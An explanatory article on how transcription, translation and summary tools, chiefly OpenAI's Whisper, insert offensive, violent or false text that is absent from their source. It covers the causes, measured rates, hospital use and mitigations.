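# Harmful content that transcription, translation, text-recognition and summary tools add on their own

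## How a tool that only converts or shortens can add harmful words

Speech recognisers, machine translators, text-recognition programs and automatic summarisers are narrow-task tools. Each is meant to convert its input, the source, faithfully into a transcript, a translation, recognised text or a summary. Their output ends up in subtitles, medical notes, digitised archives and phone notifications. Occasionally it contains an insult, a violent scene, a false accusation or a stereotype that was not in the source and that nobody tried to provoke.

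One such case comes from Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI released in September 2022. In the recording, a speaker tells how someone called her father, who thought he could climb a tree with a ladder and bring "little Fluffy" down. Whisper got all twenty words right, then added a sentence that nobody had spoken: "The others sat next to her and fondled her." *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) prints this transcript and a second one of the same words, which ends in "That's my daughter" instead.

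Added harm is offensive, dangerous or defamatory content in the output that has no basis in the source. Finding it requires comparing the output with the source. If the speaker had really talked about fondling, a transcript that left it out would have been wrong. *No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross and colleagues, 2022), the account of Meta's translation system for some 200 languages, states that a general-purpose translator should carry over whatever the source contains, including toxic language, and add none of its own. A tool that deletes a real threat from a witness statement also fails. Added harm is also narrower than hallucination, which means any fluent output that the source does not support, much of it odd but harmless.

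### From separate parts to one text generator

In older speech recognisers, an acoustic model matched stretches of audio to speech sounds, a hand-maintained pronunciation dictionary mapped those sounds to words, and a language model scored how likely each sequence of words was. *No Need for a Lexicon?* (2017) describes how engineers trained these three parts separately and then combined them. A search program looked for the word sequence with the best combined score. These systems made plenty of mistakes, and their language models already favoured common phrases. But each word in the transcript needed a dictionary entry and a pronunciation that matched some stretch of the audio, so the systems were unlikely to add a whole extra sentence.

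Developers have since replaced the parts with a single neural network that learns from pairs of recordings and transcripts. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) credits deep learning with cutting the rate of wrong words by more than half over a decade. Whisper uses a common design that first became popular in machine translation and has two halves, an encoder and a decoder.

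*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues) describes how the program works. It cuts the audio into 30-second segments and measures the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder turns these measurements into a long sequence of vectors, not text. Each vector is a list of numbers that represents the sound at one moment and the sound around it.

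The decoder writes the text one token (a word or word piece) at a time, starting from a few control tokens that set the language and the task. For each new token, it computes attention weights, which determine how much each moment of the audio counts towards that token. It combines the weighted audio vectors with a representation of the text so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The program picks one, usually the most likely, adds it to the text and runs the decoder again. The transcript ends when the program picks the end marker, which is also a token in the vocabulary.

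Write x for the source and y for the output, with tokens y₁ to y_T, the last of them the end marker. The probability of the whole output is then a product with one factor for each step:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here y_{<t} stands for the tokens already written, so every factor depends on both the source and the text so far. Radford and colleagues call their decoder "an audio-conditional language model". They trained it on earlier text from the same recording, hoping that context would help with ambiguous audio. The formula also fits the other tools. The source x is a sentence in another language for a translator, the image of a page for a vision-language model that reads scanned documents, and the message for a summariser.

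The Fluffy transcript went wrong right after the word "down". The correct next token was the end marker, but the decoder produced "The". From then on, y_{<t} included "The", the start of an unfinished sentence for the decoder to continue.

### When the source carries little information

What a model expects to come next from its training text alone, whatever the source contains, is its language prior. Bayes' rule separates it from the evidence:

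$$p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \times p(x \mid y_{<t},\, y_t)$$

The left-hand factor of the product is the language prior, and the right-hand factor measures how well the source fits the candidate token. In an invented example, the prior after the word "white" gives "rice" 0.9 and "lice" 0.1, but the speaker says "lice". On a clear recording, the sound might fit "lice" twenty times better than "rice". The scores are then 0.1 × 20 = 2 for "lice" and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for "rice", so "lice" is more likely, with a probability of 2/2.9, or 69%. If a passing lorry covers the word, the sound fits both candidates equally well, and "rice" is more likely, at 90%. Over silence, the sound favours no word, so the prior supplies the entire text unless the model has learned to output nothing there.

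A real network doesn't calculate the two factors separately, but experiments show them competing. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues generated 700 spoken sentences in which the true word was unexpected and a similar-sounding one fitted the context better, such as "white lice". Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the true one in 153 of the 700. Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper's encoder to a large language model as decoder, did so in 251. Since the two systems share an encoder, the stronger language model is the most likely cause of the difference. The sentences were designed to provoke this error, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary speech.

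The encoder processes the sound, but like the decoder, it also carries expectations about meaning. When Glazer and colleagues replaced parts of the encoder's activity with activity recorded from white noise, the change restored the spoken word in 130 of Whisper's 153 errors.

The same researchers also gave the decoder less information by passing it the unfinished output of an earlier encoder layer. One speaker had said "Yes, I need repose" and gone on about an agitating day, but Whisper's decoder produced "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." Given the same kind of input, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" for 390 of 400 recordings, whatever the language, probably because it had memorised the line from a training set. Whisper's model card, Hugging Face's *Whisper*, offers a similar hypothesis, that the model produces text nobody spoke because it mixes predicting the next word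 with transcribing the audio.

A recogniser that loses touch with the audio can produce gibberish instead of fluent prose. In *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination*, Sayed, Singh and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of two recognisers with other designs. The first predicts each step from the audio alone, while the second also keeps a record of the text so far in a small network. None of the 354 outputs they sampled was a fluent invention. Disabling the last encoder block produced jumbled letters in one system and endless repetition in the other. When left intact, the second recogniser did occasionally invent text. For example, it turned a sentence about birds that "still look like a dinosaur" into one about things that "look like a diamond sword". Together with the bathroom sentence, this suggests that a fluent invention needs both a weak signal and a decoder good enough at language to continue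 without one. Sayed and colleagues claim only that the loss of the signal is necessary.

If that reading is right, current design trends do not help. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR* (2026) reports that speech recognisers increasingly pair an audio encoder with a language model that writes token by token. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) argues that the transcript depends more on the language prior when the encoder leaves more uncertainty for the language model to resolve.

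### Three routes to added harm

The smallest kind of added harm is the substitution of a harmful word for a similar one in the source. Ramesh, KhudaBukhsh and Kumar (2022), in *'Beach' to 'Bitch'*, collected examples from automatic captions for children's videos. "Crab" became "crap", a beach towel became a "bitch towel", and in a line about being "strong and brave like heracles", "brave" became "rape". The surrounding words were mostly correct, which makes a caption look trustworthy. Similar sound is an obvious cause, but the language prior can also favor the harmful word. In a test without audio, Ramesh and colleagues had BERT, a language model that fills gaps in written text, choose between "corn" and "porn" to follow "I love". It ranked "porn" higher.

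Translation tools can replace a word with one that is similar in meaning or spelling, as well as one that sounds similar. Meta's system translated a Northern Kurdish word for "claw" as "penis". Costa-jussà and colleagues call this mistranslated toxicity because the offensive word corresponds to a word in the source.

Costa-jussà and colleagues use the term "hallucinated toxicity" for an offensive word with no counterpart in the source. It arises by the second route, in which the tool invents a word or passage. The Fluffy sentence is an example. To tell invention from mistranslation, they used a method called ALTI+, which estimates how much of each output word comes from the source (x in the formula) and how much from the text already written (y_{<t}).

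| Source language | Offensive word in the English output | Share from source | Share from text already written | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolof | "idiots" | 0.35 | 0.65 | Invented |
| Quechua | "ass" | 0.20 | 0.80 | Invented |
| Northern Kurdish | "penis" | 0.68 | 0.32 | Mistranslated from "claw" |
| German | "Nazis" | 0.77 | 0.23 | Correct |

In the Quechua case, the decoder had already written "pain in the", and the next word followed more or less automatically. These four sentences were hand-picked, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is. A high share from the source can rule out pure invention, but it does not show that the word is correct, because the Kurdish error draws on its source nearly as heavily as the correct German translation does.

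Summarisers can also add harm through the choices that shortening a text requires, such as how to treat an ambiguity. The non-profit AI Forensics tested the model behind Apple's on-device summaries with short texts in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people with different professions. A correct summary leaves the question open, as The Decoder explains in *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) reports that 77% of the summaries tied the pronoun to one profession, and 67% of those followed gender stereotypes. Because the source supports neither reading, a stereotyped choice meets the definition of added harm.

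A tool can also add harm through the details it selects, which is harder to detect. AI Forensics also found that summaries of invented news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time when that person was White and more than 80% of the time when the person was Hispanic or Asian. In social care, the London School of Economics reported in *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* that AI-written case notes left out or softened women's needs more often than similar needs in men. Every word of such a summary may be true to its source, so checking one summary against its source would reveal nothing wrong. The difference in treatment that the tool adds is visible only across many summaries of otherwise similar texts.

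### Error rates, toxicity and safety tuning

Developers usually judge transcription by word error rate (WER) and text recognition by character error rate (CER). With S substituted, D deleted and I inserted words, and N words in the correct text,

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

CER is the same fraction with characters in place of words. One of the children's captions should have read "stretchy and sticky and now we have a crab and its green", which is 12 words, or 56 characters with spaces. Writing "crap" for "crab" gives:

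- WER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 12 ≈ 8.3%
- CER = (1 + 0 + 0) / 56 ≈ 1.8%

The Fluffy transcript has twenty correct words and nine inserted ones, so its WER is 9/20, or 45%. Neither formula accounts for meaning, so "crib" would have counted as an error of the same size as "crap".

Researchers call offensive language toxicity. Costa-jussà and colleagues adopt a definition from Google's Jigsaw unit, which describes it as the use of words or phrasings "that induce offensive utterances and bad sentiments". Added toxicity is toxic language that appears in a translation but not in its source. It is only one kind of added harm. An invented prescription in a patient's notes isn't offensive, but it could do far more damage than a rude word.

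Whether a word is toxic also depends on the reader and the language. Ramesh and colleagues relied partly on a list of taboo words from a field study of the early 1990s to decide which words were unfit for children. The list includes "dog", which is an insult only in some contexts, and "gay", which they think experts should reconsider. A second list contained "killer", which is harmless in "killer whale". The problem is harder across languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues started from an English list and hired professional translators, but slurs in particular often had no equivalent, so they also allowed terms that English does not have.

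Chatbot developers rely heavily on safety tuning to keep out harmful language. After the main training, they use examples or ratings to train the model to withhold or soften harmful answers to users' requests. A transcription tool receives only a recording, so it has no request to refuse.

A tool can add harmful text without a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals), malicious input or a request for such text. Koenecke and colleagues gave Whisper no written prompt, and the people in their recordings were talking about their lives, retelling fairy tales or describing pictures. Text the tool adds on its own is harder to distinguish from text someone provokes when a speech recogniser is built on a large language model. *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking* reports that such recognisers may obey an audible "please translate" instead of transcribing it. Planting an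 instruction in a recording to produce abuse is an attack, which is a separate subject. But if a speaker just happens to say the same words, any harmful text that follows is the tool's own addition.

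## Whisper and the sentences nobody spoke

The Fluffy transcript is one of 312 Whisper transcripts with invented text that Koenecke and colleagues collected in the spring of 2023. Their recordings came from AphasiaBank, an archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group without it. Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain injury, often a stroke. Many people with it speak slowly, with long pauses.

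The sample had nearly 40 hours of English speech from 437 speakers, and 23 of those hours came from people with aphasia. The team cut the recordings into 13,140 segments of roughly one sentence each, averaging ten seconds. Speakers with aphasia accounted for 5,335 segments and the control group for 7,805. AphasiaBank includes human-typed transcripts, so the team knew what each speaker had said. The database licenses its recordings for research only, so OpenAI probably did not train Whisper on them.

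### Finding invented text by running Whisper twice

The team ran every segment through OpenAI's online service once in April 2023 and again in May, using the default settings. These include a temperature of 0, which should minimize randomness, so the two runs should have given nearly the same text. The spoken words did tend to match across runs, but invented text often changed. One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Both transcripts began "Take the bread and add butter." The April transcript continued "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter", while the May transcript included an instruction to "dip them both in the mixed egg wash and coat".

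The team used this instability to find invented text. A program picked out the segments where the two transcripts differed by several tokens and Whisper had written more than the speaker said. The researchers reviewed those segments by hand and confirmed invented text in 187 of them. It appeared in both runs for 125 segments and in only one run for the other 62, which gives the 312 transcripts (2 × 125 + 62).

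Koenecke and colleagues acknowledge that this is probably an undercount. If Whisper invented the same sentence in April and in May, the program missed it because the two transcripts agreed. The team also left out text in other languages, because checking it would have taken more resources. One such transcript, from a recording of English speech, repeats a Chinese phrase and ends with the characters for "thanks for watching". Because of the length condition, the program would also have missed invented words that replaced real ones without making the transcript longer.

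### What Whisper added, and how often

Koenecke and colleagues sorted the harmful inventions into nine kinds, in three groups.

| Group | Share of the 312 transcripts | Kinds of harm | Example of added text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetuation of violence | 19% | Physical violence or death; sexual innuendo; demographic stereotypes | "he didn't have a terror knife so he killed a number of people" |
| Inaccurate associations | 13% | Made-up names or places; made-up relationships; made-up health conditions | "What kind of handicap did she have?" |
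| False authority | 8% | Phrases typical of YouTubers or newscasters; thanks to viewers or groups; website links | "Thank you for watching!" |

The speaker in the first example had been describing a boy who was about to take an umbrella. The second speaker was telling how his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, and the third was retelling Cinderella. The shares add up to 40% because some transcripts fall into more than one group, and 38% of the transcripts contained at least one of these harms. Much of the rest was padding. After a sentence about Cinderella's dress, for instance, Whisper added "And she's wearing a pretty dress" and began to repeat it.

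The paper gives the overall rate as "roughly 1%" in its abstract and as 1.4% in its results. The two figures make sense if they have different denominators. Two runs over 13,140 segments produced about 26,280 transcripts, so:

- segments with invented text in at least one run: 187 / 13,140 ≈ 1.4%
- transcripts with invented text: 312 / 26,280 ≈ 1.2%
- transcripts with harmful invented text: 0.38 × 312 ≈ 119, and 119 / 26,280 ≈ 0.45%, or about 1 in 220

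The last figure depends on a broad definition of harm. Koenecke and colleagues count the thanks and the links as harmful because they misrepresent who is speaking and because a false link could help someone run a scam. But "Thank you for watching!" at the end of a fairy tale is hardly offensive, dangerous or defamatory. Counting only the violence group leaves about 59 transcripts, or 1 in 440.

Even the lower rate matters when readers could take the invented text for the speaker's own words. Koenecke and colleagues contrast this with an ordinary mishearing, "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", which a reader can easily correct. In the umbrella transcript, the only sign of where the boy's story ends and the invented killing begins is that the second part makes less sense.

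OpenAI updated Whisper in late November 2023. When the team reran the 187 segments on 11 December, only 12 still produced invented text. Some segments would have produced none by chance, since the inventions vary from run to run, but chance cannot explain most of the drop. In the spring, 250 of the 312 transcripts with invented text came from segments that failed in both runs, so a segment that failed once usually failed again.

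The re-test provides less evidence about new failures. Among 250 segments drawn from the full set, the team found one with invented text that had not appeared in either spring run, a question about why friends would pair people up "to go see Dorothy Maxwell". That is a rate of 0.4%, but with a sample that small the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to about 2%.

### More inventions for speakers with aphasia

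In the spring runs, Whisper invented text in 1.7% of the segments from speakers with aphasia and 1.2% of those from the control group. The two groups differed in age, education and other ways, so the team also compared a subset of 6,046 segments from speakers with similar backgrounds. The gap remained, with rates of 1.8% and 1.1% (1.82% and 1.16% in the paper's appendix).

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that Whisper invents text during pauses, when it has only background noise to transcribe. A voice-detection program found no speech in 41% of the average recording from a speaker with aphasia, compared with 15% in the control group. Within each group, though, the segments with invented text had only slightly more silence than the others (42.4% compared with 40.6% for speakers with aphasia, and 16.2% compared with 15.4% for the control group).

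The team also fitted a logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor changes the odds of an invention while the others stay fixed. Its coefficient for the non-vocal share is 0.951. Going from the control group's average of 15% to the aphasia group's 41% therefore multiplies the odds by

$$e^{0.951 \times (0.41 - 0.15)} \approx 1.28$$

Ten more spoken words raise them further, by a factor of $e^{0.056 \times 10} \approx 1.75$. Pauses do seem to matter, then, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the team matched segments for pauses and speaking speed as well as for background, speakers with aphasia still got more invented text. (The appendix prints those rates as 0.02% and 0.006% of 2,352 segments. Since 0.02% would be less than half a segment, they are presumably 2% and 0.6%.)

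*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a second study by the same team, found a much wider gap between speakers with aphasia and the control group. It returned to AphasiaBank with transcripts from October 2023, before OpenAI's update, and used longer segments, each covering everything a speaker said between two questions from the interviewer. Whisper invented text in at least 56 of 6,185 segments (0.9%). Of those 56, 53 came from speakers with aphasia, which is 1.2% of their segments, compared with 0.2% in the control group.

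The inventions also differed in kind. In 35 of the 56 files, Whisper had switched to another language, a failure the first study did not count. Another 16 contained unrelated text such as YouTube captions or website notices. Without the language switches, the rate falls to about 0.3%, so the 0.9% is less close to the earlier result than it looks.

Mei and colleagues also tested Whisper on 241 recordings and seven altered versions of each. It invented text in 150 of the 1,928 transcripts, or 7.8%. Adding loud noise throughout the recording or cutting the speaker off mid-sentence made invented text significantly more common, but adding ten seconds of silence at the start did not.

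### The other companies' zero

Koenecke and colleagues found no comparable invented text from the Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI or Rev AI services, and concluded that hallucination was at the time "an OpenAI-specific concern". Their test was too narrow to support that conclusion. The finding covers only the 187 segments that the team had picked because Whisper failed on them, so it would miss any text that the other services invented on other recordings. The team ran an older Google service on the full collection, but the paper reports its result only for those 187 segments.

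Suppose that one of these services had invented text as often as Whisper, in 1.2% of transcripts, but over unrelated segments. Among 187 segments it would produce about two inventions on average, and it would produce none at all in roughly one trial out of ten:

$$(1 - 0.012)^{187} \approx 0.10$$

A single product's clean result is therefore weak evidence. The six products together are more informative, because they made 1,122 transcripts without inventing anything. That would have been almost impossible if they all invented text at Whisper's rate, so they probably did better than Whisper on this kind of audio, unless the segments Whisper gets wrong happen to be easy for the others. But the test cannot show that they never invent text. If they did so in 1 of every 400 transcripts, there would still be about a 6% chance of finding no inventions in 1,122.

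In the second study, all six companies' services transcribed the full 6,185 segments, which gave Whisper's rivals more opportunities to invent text. Mei and colleagues again found invented text only in Whisper's transcripts, but they checked those more thoroughly. They used automatic scores to select 1,198 suspicious Whisper files for manual review, and only spot-checked the other services' transcripts.

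The services also sometimes returned no text at all, which rules out invented content but omits everything the speaker said. Google's Chirp model did this for 113 files, AssemblyAI for 75 and Whisper for only 12. More of these files came from speakers with aphasia than from the control group.

### Whisper in hospitals

The problem with Whisper became widely known in October 2024, when the Associated Press published an investigation, *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). The reporters had interviewed more than a dozen engineers, developers and academics. Schellmann is also one of the five researchers behind both AphasiaBank studies, so the reporting and the research are not fully independent.

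The people they interviewed had found far higher rates than 1%. A University of Michigan researcher studying public meetings found invented text in eight of every ten transcripts he inspected. An engineer found it in about half of more than 100 hours of transcripts, and a developer found it in nearly every one of 26,000.

These reports fit the AphasiaBank figures better than they seem to, at least for long recordings. If each ten-second stretch has a 1.2% chance of an invention, a recording of 22 minutes contains about 134 stretches, and the chance of at least one invention is

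$$1 - 0.988^{134} \approx 0.80$$

which is the Michigan researcher's eight in ten. The calculation assumes that long recordings fail at the same rate as separate sentences, and nobody in the article had drawn a random sample, so the agreement is only rough.

Burke and Schellmann reported further examples that could obviously cause harm. One speaker mentioned "two other girls and one lady", and Whisper added that they "were Black". Another talked about being ill with "viral something", and Whisper wrote that the speaker had taken "hyperactivated antibiotics", a drug that doesn't exist.

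Inventions like the second could matter most in medicine. OpenAI's documentation advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains", but hospitals were using it. Nabla, a company with offices in France and the United States, had built a tool on Whisper that transcribes and summarises consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems, including Children's Hospital Los Angeles, had started using it, and Nabla estimated that it had transcribed 7 million visits.

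Nabla's tool erased the original recording, for what the company's chief technology officer called "data safety reasons". William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, objected: "You can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." A doctor who reads the note soon after the visit may still remember that nobody mentioned an antibiotic, but a colleague who opens the file a year later has no recording to check it against.

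The company said that it knew Whisper could hallucinate, that it was addressing the problem, and that clinicians had to edit and approve each note. It had also trained its version further on medical language, so the AphasiaBank rates may not apply to its 7 million visits. Burke and Schellmann do not describe any patient injured by an invented sentence. Consultations are confidential, so such a case would be hard to find even if one exists.

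People who are deaf or hard of hearing have a similar problem with captions. Christian Vogler, who is deaf and directs a technology access programme at Gallaudet University, pointed out that they cannot tell which words are fabricated when the rest of the text looks normal.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company continually studies how to reduce hallucinations, appreciates the researchers' findings and uses such feedback in its updates.

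### Newer models on real speech

Whisper is still widely used. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) puts downloads of its large-v3 version at roughly 4.6 million a month, eight times as many as Nvidia's rival, Parakeet. OpenAI's *Create transcription* shows that the company also still sells the older Whisper V2 through its online service, under the name whisper-1.

The same service offers several successors from the GPT-4o family. OpenAI tested the one dated December 2025 on clips of background noise and of speech with gaps, and counted about 90% fewer hallucinations than with Whisper V2. It counted about 70% fewer than with the earlier GPT-4o transcription models, which implies that those had already cut Whisper's number by about two thirds. These are ratios, so a user would also need Whisper's own rate to work out how many sentences in a thousand nobody spoke.

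Developers mostly compete on word error rate. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) ranks its model first on FLEURS, a collection of sentences read aloud in many languages. Sentences read aloud have few of the long pauses and interruptions that occur in an interview with a stroke patient.

Direct counts of hallucinations vary enormously with the audio. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of Whisper and three Nvidia models on some of the most natural speech used in these studies, recordings of companies' earnings calls with speakers from 27 countries. For each clip, two annotators marked every word with no counterpart in the audio, and a third settled disagreements. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) compares European Parliament speeches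 with noisy phone calls. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) covers recordings of noise, for which the correct transcript is empty.

| Test | Systems | Audio | Share with hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | Six recent recognisers with a language model as decoder | Standard English test sets | 0.007% to 0.014% |
| *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* | The same six | Speech that mixes languages | 0.3% to 1.8% |
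| *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* | Qwen2-Audio and Voxtral-3B | Phone calls | Up to 20% |
| Barański and colleagues | Whisper large-v3 | Difficult clips from earnings calls | 23.8% |
| Barański and colleagues | Three Nvidia models | The same clips | 30.4% to 33.7% |
| *Whisper-Aware LLM* | Qwen3-ASR, Fun-ASR and Seed-ASR | Noise without speech | 25% to 29% |

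The studies define hallucination differently, so small differences between the rows mean little, but different definitions alone can't explain the wide range of rates. On clean English, the newest recognisers hallucinate in about one in 7,000 recordings or fewer, and *NIM4-ASR* (2026) dropped three benchmarks from its comparison because no model hallucinated on them. On a bad phone line, the rate can reach one in five.

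The earnings-call rates are high because Barański and colleagues chose the clips on which the seven models disagreed most, to give their annotators plenty to mark. A rough minimum for the whole collection of 57,390 clips can be calculated by assuming, very generously, that none of the clips they left out contained a hallucination. The rate is then 858 / 57,390, or 1.5%, for Whisper large-v3 and 1,217 / 57,390, or 2.1%, for Nvidia's Parakeet. Both are above the 1.2% that Koenecke and colleagues measured on AphasiaBank. This doesn't prove that recognisers have got worse, because business calls are different audio and the annotators counted single words. The Parakeet result does show that OpenAI's models are not the only ones that invent text.

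Most of what the annotators marked was trivial. The most common inventions were "you", "thank you", "okay" and "good", and on average a model's ten most frequent inventions made up 55% of its total. Barański and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o mini to grade each invention by how much it distorted the meaning. It rated as severe more than a quarter of the inventions from Whisper large-v3 and Parakeet, and more than 38% of those from Whisper large-v2 and Nvidia's two Canary models. An invented "yes" in answer to a question about debt would be a severe distortion without being offensive, so these figures cannot replace the AphasiaBank study's finding that 38% of inventions were harmful.

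Newer results on disordered speech, the closest match to AphasiaBank, are mostly word error rates (WER). *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a benchmark in which the best of four recognisers had a median WER of about 21% on speakers with aphasia. In *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, Alsayegh and Masood (2025) tested eight commercial systems on dysarthric speech, which is unclear because of nerve or muscle damage. The leading systems had a WER of 1% to 2% when the dysarthria was mild, but all eight, including Whisper large-v3, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a WER above 51% when it was severe.

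With severely affected English speakers, GPT-4o sometimes drifted into other languages, the same kind of error that made up most of the second AphasiaBank count. When Alsayegh and Masood added a written instruction to transcribe word for word, the model's error rate fell from 60.1% to 52.9%, mainly because it drifted less.

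## Why Whisper writes text over silence, and attempts to stop it

The correct transcript of a recording without speech is empty, so any words in the output are invented. Word error rate cannot be calculated when the correct transcript has no words, so researchers instead report the share of clips for which the model produces text.

Barański's group ran this experiment on Whisper large-v3 in 2025. Whisper produced text for 40.3% of the clips, according to the summary in Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*. Typical outputs were acknowledgements, subtitle-style phrases, fillers, applause markers and spelled-out animal noises. The rate also varied with clip length, which suggests that generating text token by token contributes to the problem. The group listed 30,407 phrases in all and selected 294 for a "Bag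 of Hallucinations", a list for deleting such phrases from finished transcripts.

### Mostly "so" and "thank you"

In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) tested the same model on UrbanSound8K, a collection of 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long. Whisper wrote "so" for 55.2% of the clips. Only 8.5% of the invented outputs were longer than five tokens. Some outputs are loosely related to the sound. In examples from Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, a car horn became "the train is coming up" and a barking dog became "dog, dog, dog, dog", but a rooster became "i'm the best".

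None of the non-speech studies counts how much of this text is harmful. The closest measurement is Barański and colleagues' severity rating for earnings calls, which covers distortion of meaning in recordings with speech. Judging by the phrases the non-speech studies list, most text written over pure noise is harmless. The violent and sexual inventions that Koenecke and colleagues found came from recordings of people talking, where the decoder had earlier text to build on. It has none when the recording contains only noise, such as a jackhammer. Non-speech tests may therefore show how readily a recogniser invents text but understate how harmful that text can be.

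### Subtitle credits in the training data

Many of the phrases Whisper writes over silence look like subtitles. *The Sound of Silence* (Healy, 2025) quotes users who kept getting the same lines from silent audio. In Arabic the line was "Translation by Nancy Qunqar", and in German it was a 2017 subtitling credit for the broadcaster ZDF. Romanian transcripts ended with a reminder to like and subscribe.

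Such lines also appear in transcripts of real conversations. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) reports invented sentences in four of sixteen transcripts, and another line beginning "Subtitles by" at the end of a conversation. One of the four speakers was recounting her mother's death when Whisper added "My wife, whom I loved so much."

People rarely read a subtitler's credit aloud, so Whisper almost certainly learned these lines from written subtitles. OpenAI trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying text, without checking the pairs by hand. Credits typically appear over music or silence. If enough training pairs matched a credit with silence, the model would learn to write credits over silence. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) gives such mismatched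 pairs as the cause. That remains a conjecture, because OpenAI has not released the training data, so outsiders cannot count the pairs. The Romanian line is weaker evidence than the credits, since YouTubers do say it aloud.

*Swedish Whispers; Leveraging a Massive Speech Corpus for Swedish Speech Recognition* (2025) offers a second hypothesis, that Whisper may have had too few training examples with no speech and an empty transcript. The training data for the paper's own version of Whisper included 100 hours of added non-speech audio. The two hypotheses are compatible. To return an empty transcript, the decoder has to pick the end marker as its first token, which it would rarely have had reason to do in training. The subtitle lines would then explain what it writes instead. Training on noise with empty transcripts does make Whisper write less text when there is no speech, but this doesn't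 show where the phrases came from, because it should help under either hypothesis.

### Why published rates range from 40% to 100%

Whisper has a built-in filter for text written over silence. The decoder estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech, and the program computes the average log-probability of the tokens the decoder wrote. By default, the program discards the text only if the no-speech probability is above 0.6 and the average log-probability is below −1, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37% (e⁻¹). It therefore keeps text with a higher average log-probability even when the no-speech probability is high.

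Three studies ran Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K and treated this filter in different ways.

| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Any output at all | 99.97% |
| Aparin and colleagues | A clip that passes Whisper's two-part filter | 95.98% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text that remains after dropping every clip with a no-speech probability above 0.6 | 76.08% |

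If the runs were otherwise alike, the 20-point gap between the last two rows comes from about a fifth of the clips. In those clips, Whisper estimated that nobody was speaking, but its confidence in the text it wrote was too high for the two-part filter to discard it.

The measured hallucination rate also depends on whether punctuation counts. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tested large-v3 on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room. The model produced output for all 42, but words for only 26 (61.9%). For the other 16, it produced only marks such as a lone full stop.

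The choice of sounds also changes the result. For large-v3, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala measured rates of 44.25% on ESC-50, a set of environmental sounds, and 21.35% on part of a third collection, FSD50K. They print the same FSD50K figure for Whisper small, so one of the two may be an error. Rates from different papers are therefore hardly comparable, and it is more useful to compare rates before and after a fix within one study.

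### Filters around the model

Voice activity detection uses a separate, much smaller program to label each stretch of audio as speech or non-speech, and only the speech goes to Whisper. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the detector in WhisperX, a popular package built around Whisper. Averaged over their three sets of sounds, the rate at which Whisper large-v3 wrote text when there was no speech fell from 47.2% to 5.2%. The detector discarded no clips of real speech, and the word error rate on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, also fell.

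The result depends on the detector and the audio. Wang and colleagues cite an accuracy of only 61% on ESC-50 for Silero, another common detector, which would let up to 40% of such noise through to Whisper. Audiobooks are also an easy test of whether a detector keeps all the speech, and a detector could miss more of what a faint or halting speaker says.

Users can make Whisper discard more clips, without installing anything, by lowering the cut-off for its no-speech probability. On large-v3, lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduced the average rate of invented text only from 47.2% to 46.0%, because the model's no-speech estimate is often low when it invents text. On the medium-sized model, a cut-off of 0.4 reduced the rate from 29.5% to 13.1%, but raised the share of real speech clips that Whisper wrongly discarded from 0.14% to 0.80%.

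A phrase list can be used after transcription to delete phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a short list from ESC-50, but it lowered the average only to 44.1% because it missed any invented phrase that wasn't on it. A longer list catches more, such as the one in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, which has 40,891 phrases in 100 languages. On 4,421 real recordings without speech, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched an entry in that list. However, about a fifth of the outputs on clips with speech from the same collection also matched. People really do say some of the listed phrases, such as "thank you", so a list is safe to use only after another method has established that the clip contains no speech.

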